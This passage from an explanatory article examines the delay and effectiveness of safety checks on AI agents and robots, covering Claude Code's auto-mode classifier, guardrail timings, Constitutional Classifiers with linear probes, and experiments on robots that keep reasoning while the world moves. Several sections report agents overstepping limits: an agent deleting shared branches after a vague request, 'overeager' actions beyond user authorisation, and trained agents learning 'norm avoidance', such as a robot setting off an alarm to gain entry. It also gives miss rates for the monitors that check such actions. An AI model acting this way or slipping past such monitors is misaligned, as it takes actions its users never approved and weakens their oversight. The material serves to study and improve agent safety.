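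In a larger maze, strict priority led Pac-Man to stay at its starting point, where it could never break the rule. Trained agents can also learn to get around a rule, which Alcaraz (2026) calls "norm avoidance" in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*. For example, a delivery robot that may enter a ward only while an alarm is sounding might learn to set off the alarm.

Neufeld's penalties also can't express some common kinds of rule. Someone who breaks a promise should at least apologise, but the method gives the same penalty whether or not they do. *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts* (Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, 2024) reports a different training method that handles such duties in its case studies, as well as exceptions and obligations with a time limit.

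### Proving the procedure correct beforehand

Designers can also keep the reasoning at run time and prove in advance that it follows the intended priorities. Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015) did this in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* for a consequence engine like the one in Winfield's robots. They rewrote the engine so that they could test it with a model checker, a program that explores every possible run of another program.

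The engine had four unnamed actions to choose from. Each could have any combination of four outcomes: the human falls into the hole, the robot falls in, the human collides with something, or the robot does. That makes 16 combinations for each action and 65,536 for all four together. The checker went through them all and proved, for instance, that the engine would choose an action that let the human fall into the hole only if every other action did too.

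A robot can't repeat such a proof between actions, because the proof has to cover every situation that might arise, while the engine only has to handle the current one. If each combination took 1 ms, four actions would take about a minute, five would take 17 minutes, and six would take nearly five hours. Thirty actions, the number Winfield's first robot simulated, would produce more than 10<sup>36</sup> combinations. Measured times also grow steeply, as they did when Bremner and colleagues went from two options to three.

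The proof covers every combination of predicted outcomes, so the robot doesn't need a new one each time someone moves. The robot's designers need a new proof only if they change the engine, its priorities or the kinds of outcome it considers.

The proof takes the engine's predictions as given. To study whether people would be safe, Dennis and colleagues put the engine into a simulated robot on a 5-by-5 grid, with a hole in the middle and two humans who might walk towards it. They proved that the first human would never fall in if the robot believed this human was in danger and believed it had a clear path to them. But the second human fell in with a probability of about 72%, because the robot's first move always took it to a far corner, which left the hole between the robot and the second human. These figures depend heavily on the model, in which the robot, unlike any real one, could reach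 any square in a single step.

### What has to wait until the moment of action

An agent still has to find out what situation it is in, however much reasoning it has stored. The robot can't use the shield's table until it knows which square the person is on, and finding that out takes time, as it did in Bricher and Müller's factory tests. The facts can also change after the check. The trained and supervised Pac-Man ate one ghost in its 1,000 test games. The ghost was not edible when the prover approved the move, but Pac-Man collided with it just as Pac-Man ate the power pellet.

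Rules change too, and how much work a change takes depends on where the reasoning is stored. With the supervisor, someone adds a rule and the prover uses it at the next step. A shield needs a new table, and a verified engine may need a new proof. Neufeld and colleagues point out that if the values are part of an agent's training, even a small change means retraining it from scratch.

Retraining may not be enough either. In the larger maze, Neufeld added a rule that allowed Pac-Man to eat the blue ghost but not the orange one. With the prover checking its moves, an agent trained only on points ate 0.831 blue ghosts per game and no orange ones. An agent trained with penalties under the new rule kept avoiding both, because its inputs recorded how many ghosts were nearby but not their colour. It did not learn to eat the blue ghost until Neufeld gave it separate inputs for the two ghosts.

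Situations outside the model are the hardest to prepare for. In *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics*, a survey of the field, Nallur (2020) criticises fixed rules because an autonomous agent must handle situations its designers did not anticipate. Nallur also criticises model checking because it assumes a context the designers did anticipate. An agent may not notice that it has left the model. Suppose the shield's table covers a robot and one person, and a second person walks in. If the robot tracks only the first person, it will still find an entry for its own square and that person's just as quickly, but the entry may allow it to drive into the second person.

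## How much delay does a language-model check add to a software agent?

A language model can judge an action that no rule author foresaw, because it can compare the action with what the user asked for. But each check takes from about a third of a second to several seconds, far longer than evaluating a written rule. That delay is acceptable for many software agents, since their steps often take seconds anyway. Their designers still save time by sending as few actions as possible to the model and keeping most of its answers short.

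### How auto mode checks an action

Claude Code is a programming agent made by the AI company Anthropic. It edits files, fetches web pages and runs shell commands, which are typed instructions to the operating system. It originally asked the user for permission before running a command or changing a file. In 2026, Anthropic introduced "auto mode", in which a second language model reviews actions in the user's place. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes three routes that an action can take:

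1. **Harmless tools skip the check.** These include reading files and searching text. Users can add narrow rules of their own, such as one that always allows a code formatter.
2. **Edits inside the project also skip it.** The user can review and undo them with version control, which keeps earlier versions of the files.
3. **Everything else goes to the checking model.** This includes shell commands, web requests and changes to files outside the project.

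The model's review is a blocking check with two stages. In the first, the model reads the user's messages and the agent's actions and writes a single token (a word or part of a word), "yes" to block the action or "no" to allow it. It is instructed to block if in doubt. The second stage runs only after a "yes". The model then rereads the same material and reasons in writing before giving a final verdict.

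A language model writes one token at a time, so a one-token answer is much quicker than a few paragraphs of reasoning. Only the last instruction differs between the two stages, so the model can save time in the second stage by reusing nearly all of its work from reading the material the first time.

In one case from Anthropic's records, a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work on the same code), and the agent tried to delete branches from the shared server. Anthropic says auto mode would block this because the request was vague, the deletion was irreversible, and the user may only have meant the branches on their own computer.

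When auto mode blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. According to Anthropic's current documentation, *Permission modes*, Claude Code also denies an action if the check itself fails or times out.

### Fewer false alarms, more misses

Anthropic tested auto mode on three sets of actions. The first, used to measure the false-positive rate, was 10,000 real tool calls from its employees' work. The second was 52 real "overeager" actions, in which the agent went beyond what the user had authorised. The third was 1,000 synthetic attempts to send private data somewhere it should not go.

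| | Harmless actions blocked | Overeager actions missed | Synthetic data leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Filter and reasoning | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

Out of 1,000 harmless actions, the filter flags 85 and the reasoning stage clears 81 of them. But the reasoning stage also clears about one in nine of the overeager actions that the filter caught. It only receives actions that the filter has flagged, so it can't lower the false-negative rate by catching actions the filter missed.

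In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classed it as something the user had agreed to. For example, someone who asks the agent to tidy up a proposed code change hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

The miss rate comes from only 52 cases, so by a standard statistical estimate, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 29%. The tests also used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the checking model. The default is now Sonnet 5, so current rates may differ.

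*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), an outside test of coding agents on tasks that could easily go wrong, found a modest benefit from auto mode. The agent caused harm in 14.8% of tasks with auto mode and in 19.7% with no approval step. The agent and the checking model both came from other companies, and the run without approval used different agent software, so this isn't a clean test of Anthropic's product. The researchers were also comparing auto mode with their own check.

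### Working out the average delay

Let t<sub>1</sub> be the time that the filter takes, t<sub>2</sub> the time that the reasoning takes, and p the share of checked actions that the filter flags. Every checked action waits for the filter, and a share p of them also wait for the reasoning, so

average delay = t<sub>1</sub> + p × t<sub>2</sub>

Anthropic has not published either time. Its launch announcement, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, says only that auto mode "may have a small impact" on delay, and the documentation says that each check adds a round trip to a server. Wu and colleagues give no delay for auto mode either, but they timed several other checks on a coding agent's commands.

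| Check | Median delay | 95% of checks finish within |
|---|---|---|
| CARE, which relies mainly on written rules | Less than 0.01 s | 0.01 s |
| Qwen3Guard, a small classifier | 0.31 s | 0.44 s |
| gpt-oss-safeguard, a small reasoning model | 0.64 s | 1.33 s |
| A general-purpose model that reads the whole conversation | 3.28 s | 11.39 s |

Based on these figures, we assume that auto mode's filter takes 0.3 seconds and its reasoning takes 3.3 seconds. We set p to 8.5%, the share of harmless actions that the filter flagged, because nearly all real actions are presumably harmless. The average delay is then 0.3 + 0.085 × 3.3, or about 0.58 seconds.

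In this example, about 91.5% of actions wait 0.3 seconds and the rest, which the filter flags, wait 3.6 seconds, for an average of 0.58 seconds. If every action went straight to the reasoning stage, each would wait 3.3 seconds. The filter therefore adds 0.3 seconds to the wait for flagged actions and shortens it by 3 seconds for all the others. It reduces the average delay as long as it flags fewer than about 91% of actions.

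The value of p is also uncertain, because Anthropic doesn't specify whether its 10,000 tool calls include those that skip the check. If half of them skipped it, all the flagged actions came from the other half, so p is 17% and the average delay rises to 0.86 seconds. The value of p also depends on the agent's work. In Wu and colleagues' tests, auto mode blocked 10.1% of the agent's commands, so the reasoning stage must have run on at least that share.

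The reasoning stage can save time overall because it reduces false alarms, which also delay the agent. Suppose the agent loses 10 seconds finding another way to proceed each time the check blocks a harmless action. With the filter alone, the average delay per harmless action would be 0.3 + 0.085 × 10, or 1.15 seconds. With both stages, it would be 0.58 + 0.004 × 10, or 0.62 seconds. On these assumptions, the reasoning stage saves time whenever a false alarm delays the agent by more than about 3.5 seconds. However, it also lets more dangerous actions through.

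### How the delay compares with the agent's other work

The actions that skip auto mode's check are some of the quickest. In SyFI TraceLab, a public collection of coding-agent logs, Claude Code takes a median of 27 ms to read a file, 75 ms to edit one and 329 ms to run a shell command. A 0.3-second filter would make a typical edit take five times as long but only about double the time for a typical shell command. The proportional slowdown may be larger, because *TraceLab* (2026), the paper behind the collection, derives Claude's times from when each call started and returned, which could include some waiting.

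Most of the time that agents spend on tools goes to a few very long calls. In the same logs, which also cover OpenAI's coding agent Codex, the 3.4% of calls that took more than a minute made up 83.6% of the total tool time, while the 61.3% that took less than a second made up 0.6%. If a task includes a ten-minute test run, 50 checks at 0.58 seconds each would add 29 seconds.

The delay matters more when an agent makes many short calls and each needs a slow check. A designer can then use simple rules to decide which steps need the model. *S³* (Xiao, Wang and Sun, 2026) tested this with a simulated household agent watched by a second, "guard" agent. Without the rules, the guard ran an average of 25 to 37 times per task, depending on the type of risk. With them, it ran 10 to 16 times, and no attack succeeded in either case. The paper does not report times, because they depend heavily on the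 servers and hardware. If each call took 1.57 seconds, like the check in *SAFETY SENTRY*, going from 25 calls to 11 would save about 22 seconds per task.

Some checks spend extra time gathering evidence because the text of a command doesn't always show what it will do. A command that clears temporary files in one project might delete source code in another if that project's settings are wrong. Wu and colleagues built a check called Caper that first runs the command in an isolated container, then gives a language model a short report of what changed. If the model rejects the command, Caper restores the earlier state.

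Running the command this way adds about half a second if the model allows it and 1.5 seconds if it doesn't. But the model's typical verdict took 3.2 seconds with the report and 3.3 without it, and 95% of verdicts arrived within 6.4 seconds with the report instead of 11.4. In tests with harmful side effects hidden in a project's own tools, the check interrupted 1.0% of harmless tasks with the report, compared with 61.8% without it.

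### Adding several checks to a chatbot

The chip company NVIDIA has published timings for its own guardrail software. In *Measuring the Effectiveness and Performance of AI Guardrails in Generative AI Applications*, testers added three kinds of check, one after another, to a chatbot that answered questions about a company.

| Checks in use | Average response time | 95% of responses finish within | Policy violations detected |
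|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.91 s | 0.97 s | 75% |
| Content moderation | 1.29 s | 1.38 s | 83% |
| Plus jailbreak detection | 1.36 s | 1.45 s | 89% |
| Plus topic control | 1.44 s | 1.66 s | 99% |

A jailbreak is a prompt designed to make a model ignore its safety rules. The 75% in the first row comes from the chatbot's own instructions and training, with no separate check.

Content moderation added 0.38 seconds, while the other two checks added 0.07 and 0.08 seconds. One likely reason is that content moderation examines both the user's message and the reply, whereas the others examine only the message. A check on the complete reply can't start until the chatbot has finished writing it.

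All three checks together added 0.53 seconds to the average response, making it 58% slower. Someone using a chatbot may hardly notice that delay, but an agent that called the model 30 times in a row with the same checks would take about 16 seconds longer. This is a rough estimate, because NVIDIA tested 215 chatbot interactions and no agents that take actions. A buyer would also want independent timings, since NVIDIA sells the checks.

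### What happens when a person does the checking

People can take far longer than a model to respond. In SyFI TraceLab's logs, Claude Code presented a plan and waited for the user's response 672 times, for a total of about 239 hours, or an average of 21 minutes per wait. Some users had probably left their desks, so a typical wait may be much shorter.

SyFI TraceLab measured all the waiting around each Codex command from logs. This includes starting the shell and scheduling as well as approval, so it gives only an upper limit on how long approval takes. The median wait was 0.16 seconds, so most commands can't have waited long for a person. But the average was 1.38 seconds, and the longest 1% of waits were over 10 seconds.

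Users also accept 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the commands are probably safe, so this rate alone doesn't prove that users are careless. But the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents, which suggests they look at plans more carefully.

To find out how well people catch dangerous commands, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research company for a coding study. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study was measuring, and approving the dangerous command did not run it.

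The testers blocked the dangerous command in 143 cases (13.6%), while auto mode blocked it in 937 (89%). Auto mode blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, and the testers blocked 6 that auto mode allowed. Requiring approval from both would have blocked 943 commands, only 6 more than auto mode alone, and every command would have had to wait for a person.

The testers' block rate for dangerous commands also fell during a session, from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's block rate did not change with the length of the session.

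The study has important limits. Anthropic was testing its own product and used the results to support making auto mode the default. The testers worked in a test environment with none of their own code at risk, so they may have been less careful than at work. The commands were also meant to be obviously dangerous. In Anthropic's test on real overeager actions, which are harder to judge, auto mode caught 83%. Anthropic also doesn't report how many harmless commands auto mode would have blocked in the study.

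Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users could choose their mode, so the two groups may have differed in other ways, and a language model graded the sessions. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

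### Computing cost is different from delay

How long a check delays an agent doesn't depend only on how much computing power the check uses. Two checks that run at the same time on separate machines use twice the computing power of one, but the agent waits only for the slower one. Sending a message to a distant server uses almost no computing power but still takes time.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built at Anthropic that was designed to keep delay low but increased the computing needed to run a chatbot by 23.7%. The classifiers are language models that screen the chatbot's conversations for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They are trained on artificial examples based on a written list of what is and isn't allowed, which the researchers call a constitution.

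This doesn't mean that replies took 23.7% longer. One classifier reads the user's message, and another scores the reply token by token as the chatbot writes it, so the user can start reading before the reply is complete. The system stops the reply if the score gets too high. Sharma and colleagues list computing cost, delay and the time to the first token as separate requirements.

By 2026, Anthropic had reduced the extra computing to about 1%, according to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, explain how. They first built a more accurate classifier that reads the message and reply together, but it cost 50% more than the earlier system. They then put a cheaper classifier in front of it as a filter, much like the one in auto mode. The average computing cost has the same form as the average delay:

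average cost = c<sub>1</sub> + p × c<sub>2</sub>

Here c<sub>1</sub> is the compute the filter uses per conversation, c<sub>2</sub> is the compute the full classifier uses, and p is the share of conversations that the filter passes on. If c<sub>2</sub> is 1, the filter used about a third and passed on about 10% of conversations, for an average of 0.43 per conversation. The filter accounted for most of that because it had to run on every conversation.

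The researchers therefore replaced the filter with a linear probe, which costs almost nothing to run. As a language model processes each token, every layer of its network produces a long list of numbers, which the model uses to work out what to write next and then normally discards. The probe multiplies each of these numbers by a weight and adds up the results:

score = σ(w · h + b)

where h is the list of numbers, w the list of weights, b a constant, and σ a function that turns the total into a score between 0 and 1. The researchers set the weights by training the probe on conversations labelled harmful or harmless. In use, the probe averages its scores over recent tokens, so a single odd word is unlikely to set it off.

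The probe needs little compute because it reuses computation the chatbot has already done. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on a mid-sized model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while even a small separate classifier needs about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many. In separate tests, Anthropic found that linear probes performed about as well as a classifier 2% the size of the main model.

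In a month of real traffic, the probe passed 5.5% of conversations on to the next stage. With c<sub>1</sub> close to zero, average compute falls from 0.43 to about 0.055, which matches the eightfold saving the researchers report. The new system would have refused 0.05% of queries, compared with the 0.38% Sharma and colleagues reported for theirs. Testers found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts to break the new system.

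A probe could also reduce the delay for an agent, since its score would be ready almost as soon as the agent finished writing a command. But these probes look for weapons-related text, so their results don't show that one could recognise an overeager deletion. A probe also needs access to the model's internal numbers, so developers who use another company's model over the internet usually can't add one themselves.

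Claude Code's documentation describes a similar, newer arrangement in which Anthropic's server reviews actions as part of the agent's ordinary requests to the main model, instead of through a separate request to the checking model. This could save a round trip, though Anthropic gives no timings.

### When many agents share one checker

The amount of computing each check needs starts to affect delay when many agents use the same checker. If each check needs less computing, the same hardware can serve more agents before a queue forms.

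Suppose that several agents share a checker that handles one action at a time and uses the assumed times from the auto mode example. Each agent sends an action every 10 seconds on average, at random moments. A standard formula from queueing theory gives the average wait before a check begins:

W = U / (1 − U) × S<sub>2</sub> / (2S)

U is the checker's load, the share of time it is busy. S is the average length of a check, 0.58 seconds, and S<sub>2</sub> is the average of the squared lengths, 0.915 × 0.3² + 0.085 × 3.6², or about 1.18. The second fraction is about 1.02 seconds, so the wait depends almost entirely on the load.

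| Agents | Load | Average wait in the queue | Average time to a verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 29% | 0.4 s | 1.0 s |
| 10 | 58% | 1.4 s | 2.0 s |
| 15 | 87% | About 7 s | About 7.5 s |
| 16 | 93% | About 13 s | About 14 s |
| 17 | 99% | Over a minute | Over a minute |
| 18 | 104% | Keeps growing | Keeps growing |

Going from 5 agents to 10 adds a second to the average time to a verdict, but going from 15 to 16 adds about six seconds. Near capacity, the checker has little idle time to clear the queue, so a short burst of requests can delay every agent long afterwards.

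Long checks make the waiting worse. If every check took exactly 0.58 seconds, the average wait with 15 agents would be about 2 seconds instead of 7. With two-stage checks, one flagged action occupies the checker for 3.6 seconds while other actions wait, including many harmless ones that need only the filter.

The table was calculated on the assumption that agents keep sending actions at the same rate however long the queue gets. If each agent instead waits for its verdict before continuing, the queue can't grow forever, but the agents slow down. The checker can complete about 1.7 checks per second, so each of 34 agents would get a verdict only about once every 20 seconds, half as often as it needs one. Real language-model servers can work on many requests at once, so they can serve far more agents, but waiting times still climb as a server approaches its limit.

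A second checker reduces the delay, especially if one runs only the filter and the other only the reasoning. With 15 agents, each checker would be busy less than half the time. On average, an action would get its verdict in about 0.4 seconds if the filter clears it and about 5 seconds if the filter flags it. Flagged actions would not hold up the harmless ones behind them.

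## Does thinking longer make an agent safer when the world keeps moving?

A language-model check on a coding agent can take several seconds, but the files it protects usually don't change in that time. On a city pavement, people and traffic keep moving. A robot that stands still to reason may choose a better action, but it also spends longer in people's way while its view of the street goes out of date. In a large simulated test, more reasoning led to slightly fewer collisions while the robot was moving and far more collisions while it was standing still.

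### The same streets, paused and running

*RT-SAFE* (Xu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) tested eight vision-language models, which are language models that also take images as input. Each model steered a simulated delivery robot along 36 routes on five city maps, past pedestrians, vehicles, loose objects and patches of oil and water. At every step, the model received pictures from the robot's camera and the direction of the next waypoint, then picked one of 16 actions: seven moves of 1 to 4 metres, six turns, and three waits of 1 to 3 seconds. The robot didn't start its next action until the model's complete answer arrived. In one step, a model took 5.8 seconds to decide that the robot should wait one second for a pedestrian to pass.

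The researchers ran every route in two modes. In one, the simulator froze while the model worked out its answer, and in the other, people and vehicles kept moving. The table gives the results for the most crowded setting, with 288 runs in each mode. A safety event is a collision, contact with a hazard such as oil, or a traffic violation.

| | World paused during thinking | World running |
|---|---|---|
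| Robot reached its destination | 91.3% | 94.1% |
| Robot reached it without a safety event | 19.8% | 0.7% |
| Collisions per run | 3.31 | 40.68 |
| Collisions while acting | 3.31 | 6.38 |
| Collisions while thinking | 0 | 34.31 |
| Decisions per run | 46.4 | 59.7 |

When the world kept moving while the model was thinking, only two of the 288 runs were free of safety events. About 84% of the collisions happened during that thinking time. The arrival rate does not reflect this, because hitting a pedestrian delayed the robot by at most six seconds. Only a collision with a vehicle, or repeated collisions with a building, ended a run early.

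The paused test also poorly predicted which model would do best with the world running. Grok 4.6 had the third-fewest collisions with the world paused (2.69 per run) but the most with it running (78.36). Claude Fable 5.1 ranked in the middle in the paused test but had the fewest collisions in the running one.

### Time spent in the way

A model that responds slowly can make up for some of the delay by making fewer decisions. Xu and colleagues therefore estimated how long each robot spent waiting for answers:

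exposure = average response time × average number of decisions

The table applies this formula to their figures with the world running, averaged over three levels of crowding.

| Model | Response time | Decisions per run | Exposure | Collisions per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 4.9 s | 54.6 | 4.5 min | 19.6 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 6.6 s | 51.7 | 5.7 min | 22.4 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 5.9 s | 58.9 | 5.8 min | 20.9 |
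| GPT-5.6 Sol | 8.4 s | 69.1 | 9.7 min | 25.6 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 11.2 s | 66.7 | 12.5 min | 27.7 |
| Inkling | 26.0 s | 38.5 | 16.7 min | 21.9 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 40.4 s | 52.4 | 35.3 min | 51.4 |
| Grok 4.6 | 40.4 s | 60.9 | 41.0 min | 59.5 |

Exposure accounts for 93% of the variation between models in collisions, while response time alone accounts for 78%. The number of decisions also matters. Inkling took more than twice as long as Gemini to respond, but it chose longer moves and made far fewer decisions, and its robot had fewer collisions.

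A straight line fitted to these figures rises by about one collision for every 57 seconds of extra exposure. With only eight models, this pattern doesn't prove that the exposure caused all of those collisions. Collisions could also raise exposure, if a robot that bumps into things needs more decisions to finish its route. The line is also unreliable for much faster agents, since it predicts about 14 collisions for an agent that takes no time to think, whereas the robots in the paused test averaged 3.3 even in the most crowded streets.

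### More reasoning for each decision

Most of these models have a setting for reasoning effort, which controls how much they reason before answering. Xu and colleagues ran each model at three levels on the crowded routes while the world kept running. Claude Fable 5.1's results show both the benefit and the drawback of more reasoning.

| Effort | Response time | Decisions per run | Exposure | Collisions while acting | Collisions while thinking |
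|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 2.8 s | 113.6 | 5.3 min | 6.0 | 19.3 |
| High (the default) | 5.8 s | 56.3 | 5.4 min | 5.4 | 13.6 |
| Max | 51.9 s | 51.6 | 44.6 min | 4.2 | 60.7 |

Raising effort from low to high doubled the response time but halved the number of decisions, so the robot spent about as long waiting for responses as before. Turns and waits fell from 59% of Fable's choices to 7%, and the robot had fewer collisions of both kinds.

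Raising Fable's effort from high to max made its responses take nine times as long but cut the number of decisions per run by fewer than five. That reduction would have offset about half a second of extra thinking per decision, but Fable used 46 seconds. The robot had 1.2 fewer collisions while acting but 47 more while thinking.

Across all eight models, raising reasoning effort from the default to the highest level reduced average collisions while acting from 6.4 to 5.9 per run, but increased collisions while thinking from 34.3 to 56.1. The change in collisions while acting varied widely between models. They fell for five models but rose for three, including GPT-6 Astra, which went from 8.0 to 17.0. Excluding Astra, the average fell from 6.2 to 4.3.

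Seven of the eight models had more collisions in total at the highest effort than at their default. The exception was GPT-5.6 Sol, whose default is its lowest effort. The lowest effort was safest for five models, but Fable, Sonnet and Sol had their fewest collisions at the middle level.

### How much the collision counts can support

The 34 collisions during thinking weren't necessarily 34 serious accidents. They include people bumping into a stationary robot, and the simulator can count one long contact as several collisions. The pedestrians also follow scripts, while real people might walk around a robot that is standing still.

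Collisions with vehicles, probably the most dangerous kind, show a different pattern. They ended 25 runs with the world paused and 17 with it running. Raising effort from the default to the highest level reduced the number from 17 to 14. These numbers are too small to show that thinking longer protects a robot from traffic, but they don't suggest that it leads to more vehicle collisions.

Collisions while acting are better evidence that old observations make actions less safe. They rose about 50%, from 0.071 per decision with the world paused to 0.107 with it running, even though the robots chose shorter moves. Some of these may also be bumps, because the simulator counts contacts during a robot's recovery from a collision as part of the action.

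The two modes also had different instructions, with the running-mode prompt warning the models that long moves were riskier when the surroundings were changing quickly. The share of 4-metre moves fell from 32.7% to 15.2%, so the robots needed more decisions and spent longer waiting. This probably explains only a small part of the difference between the modes. If the robots had made as few decisions as in the paused mode, and collisions during thinking had fallen in proportion, there would still have been about 27 such collisions per run.

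Chance can also affect the comparison between models. When the researchers repeated eight routes with different pedestrians and traffic, Sol's average number of collisions varied little, but DeepSeek's had a standard deviation of 19 around an average of 55. That much variation is enough to change the ranking of some models, but not to explain a rise from 3 to 41 collisions.

A more basic limit is that the robots had no faster controller to move them out of the way while the model was thinking. The result applies to robots that rely on one slow model for everything. Agents that pair a fast model with a slow one may do much better.

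Xu and colleagues also studied the reasoning that chooses an action, with no separate safety check afterward. Their figures still allow a rough estimate of how many collisions a blocking check would have to prevent on the same robots. In the crowded setting, the models averaged about 19 minutes of thinking per run, with one collision for every 33 seconds of thinking. A check that took 1.57 seconds, like the one in *SAFETY SENTRY*, would add 94 seconds over 60 decisions, and so about 2.8 collisions. To offset these, it would have to prevent 44% of the collisions that happen while the robot is acting. A 10 ms rule check would add about 0.02 collisions per run, so it would need to prevent one collision in every 55 runs.

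This calculation treats every collision as equally bad. If a robot driving into someone is much worse than someone bumping into a stationary robot, the slow check could be worthwhile even if it adds more collisions than it prevents.

### The same games under different clocks

A robot can usually stop while it thinks, but many systems can't. In *The World Won't Wait*, Pan, Li and colleagues (2026) tested agents on six kinds of computer game in which the last command stays in force until the next one arrives. If Mario is running towards an enemy, he keeps running while the model decides whether to jump.

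They compared two models on the same tasks at four clock settings. GPT-6.1-sol, a reasoning model, took about 19 seconds per response. Jev is a decision model, which scores a list of possible actions instead of writing an answer, and took about half a second. The table shows average progress in the six games, where 100 means reaching the target the researchers set for each game.

| Game clock | GPT-6.1-sol | Jev |
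|---|---|---|
| Paused during each response | 43.9 | 28.3 |
| Normal speed | 1.5 | 13.5 |
| 1.5 times normal speed | 1.5 | 10.9 |
| Twice normal speed | 1.5 | 6.6 |

GPT-6.1-sol did better than Jev in five of the six games when they were paused. At normal speed, GPT-6.1-sol made almost no progress, so speeding up the clock hardly changed its score. Jev also lost more than half of its score when the games kept running, even though it answered in half a second.

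In one example from Snake, a delay of less than a second made a safe move unsafe. The snake moves one square every 667 ms. Turning left was safe when the model received the position, but the model took 824 ms to answer. By then the snake had moved down a square, and the left turn took it into a decoy that ended the game.

The delay can also continue after the model answers. Pan and colleagues distinguish the response time from the *action age*, which runs from the observation until the command takes effect. If a game accepts commands only at certain moments, an answer that just misses one has to wait for the next. A safety check on a machine with a fixed control cycle would have the same problem.

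Once a model was quick enough to take part in the game, the quality of its choices mattered more than a few tenths of a second in speed. Of the 13 models that Pan and colleagues tested at normal speed, the two best took 0.65 and 0.82 seconds per response and scored between 16 and 17. The three fastest took between 0.25 and 0.31 seconds and scored between 7 and 13.

The games measure progress, not safety, although losing often means a crash. The models also received written descriptions of each game, so the delays don't include the time a robot would need to interpret camera images.

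Pausing the world can also make repeated attempts look more practical than they are. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) reports tests that allowed GPT-6 Astra up to ten times the usual number of steps in simulated robot tasks. On one set of tasks, its success rate roughly tripled because it could notice a failed grasp and try again. The researchers found that real robots could not easily improve their success rate by taking more time, because of safety constraints, mechanical limits and the need to act in real time.

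### When faster decisions make the task slower

Cutting the time for each decision can backfire too. Many robot arms use a model that works out a short series of movements, called a chunk, carries it out, and then works out the next one. If the arm stops to compute between chunks, the time for a task is

task time = number of chunks × (computing time + movement time)

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Speedup Paradox*, studied ways to reduce the computing time. One is to give the model fewer steps to refine a rough first version of the movement. Each chunk is then ready sooner, but the movements are less precise, so the arm may need more chunks to finish its task.

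They tested this on a real robot arm picking up a cube and putting it in a box. On a fast graphics card, cutting the number of refinement steps from ten to one lengthened the task from 37.1 to 44.6 seconds. With delays set to match a slower computer, the arm took 119.2 seconds with ten steps, 108.5 with five and 159.5 with one. They ran only five trials at each setting and counted times only from the successful ones, so the exact figures are uncertain.

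In a second task, the arm had to grasp a cube on a moving conveyor belt. Each of 30 trials was worth up to two points. With delays matching a slower computer, the arm scored 45 out of 60 with four refinement steps but only 26 with sixteen, because the cube moved further while the model was computing. On the fast graphics card, sixteen steps did slightly better than four, scoring 50 to 48. With a single step, the arm's movements were too crude to score any points at either speed.

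Whether more computing helps also depends on the task. In separate simulations, the researchers varied the number of refinement steps on one slow computer and ran 1,024 trials of each combination.

| Refinement steps | Computing time | Grasping succeeds | Running succeeds | Walking succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 ms | 98% | 74% | 3% |
| 2 | 23 ms | 52% | 80% | 46% |
| 3 | 33 ms | 25% | 82% | 51% |
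| 4 | 46 ms | 26% | 83% | 37% |
| 5 | 58 ms | 23% | 83% | 29% |

Grasping needs a quick response and gains almost nothing from a more refined movement, so one step is best. Running tolerates the delay, and its success rate rises as the movements improve. Walking needs both speed and precision, and three steps work best. Testing the model with the simulator paused would not reveal these settings, since grasping with five steps succeeded about 97% of the time without any delay, compared with 23% when the simulator kept running.

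Wang, Chen and colleagues describe success in a moving scene as a balance between the quality of the action and how outdated the observation behind it has become. This resembles Russell and Wefald's rule for when to stop thinking, with the outdated observation as the drawback of delay. Delay also meant that the city robots could come to harm before they acted at all.

Software agents can lose time in a similar way. *cua-speedrun* (2026) tested agents that operate a computer through screenshots and clicks. A faster way of handling screenshots and commands cut the processing time outside the model from 12.68 to 0.34 seconds per task, but total task time rose from 89.5 to 99.0 seconds. The agents took more steps, partly because a screenshot could now arrive before the screen had changed. In one case, an agent opened a "Save As" window, received a screenshot that didn't show it, and requested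 another 5.8 seconds later.

Making decisions faster can also backfire. *General Decision Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which Jev chose each action for a customer-service agent. The typical task finished sooner, but the agent completed fewer tasks and the slowest ones took longer, because one wrong choice could lead to several more steps.

### Training an agent to allow for its own delay

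An agent that can't become faster may still learn to act more safely at its own speed. Xu and colleagues tested this by training a small vision-language model, Qwen3.5-4B, in their simulated city. They delayed every decision by three seconds, about as long as the untrained model took to answer.

The first training data came from a program that planned routes around pedestrians under the same three-second delay, using information the model could not see, such as the pedestrians' exact speeds. The researchers then trained the model on the recorded runs with reinforcement learning. The model earned 1 point for each metre of progress and lost 0.1 for each second of thinking or acting. A collision subtracted 10 points if the robot was acting and 5 if the model was thinking. The researchers then let the trained model drive, added its runs to the data and trained a new version from scratch.

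They tested the results on 16 routes in cities the model had not seen in training, with two versions of the traffic on each route.

| Agent | Reached its destination | Collisions per 100 m | Progress per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 25.0% | 17.8 | 0.62 m |
| Trained to copy the planning program | 87.5% | 6.7 | 2.08 m |
| Reinforcement learning on the program's runs | 78.1% | 3.7 | 3.25 m |
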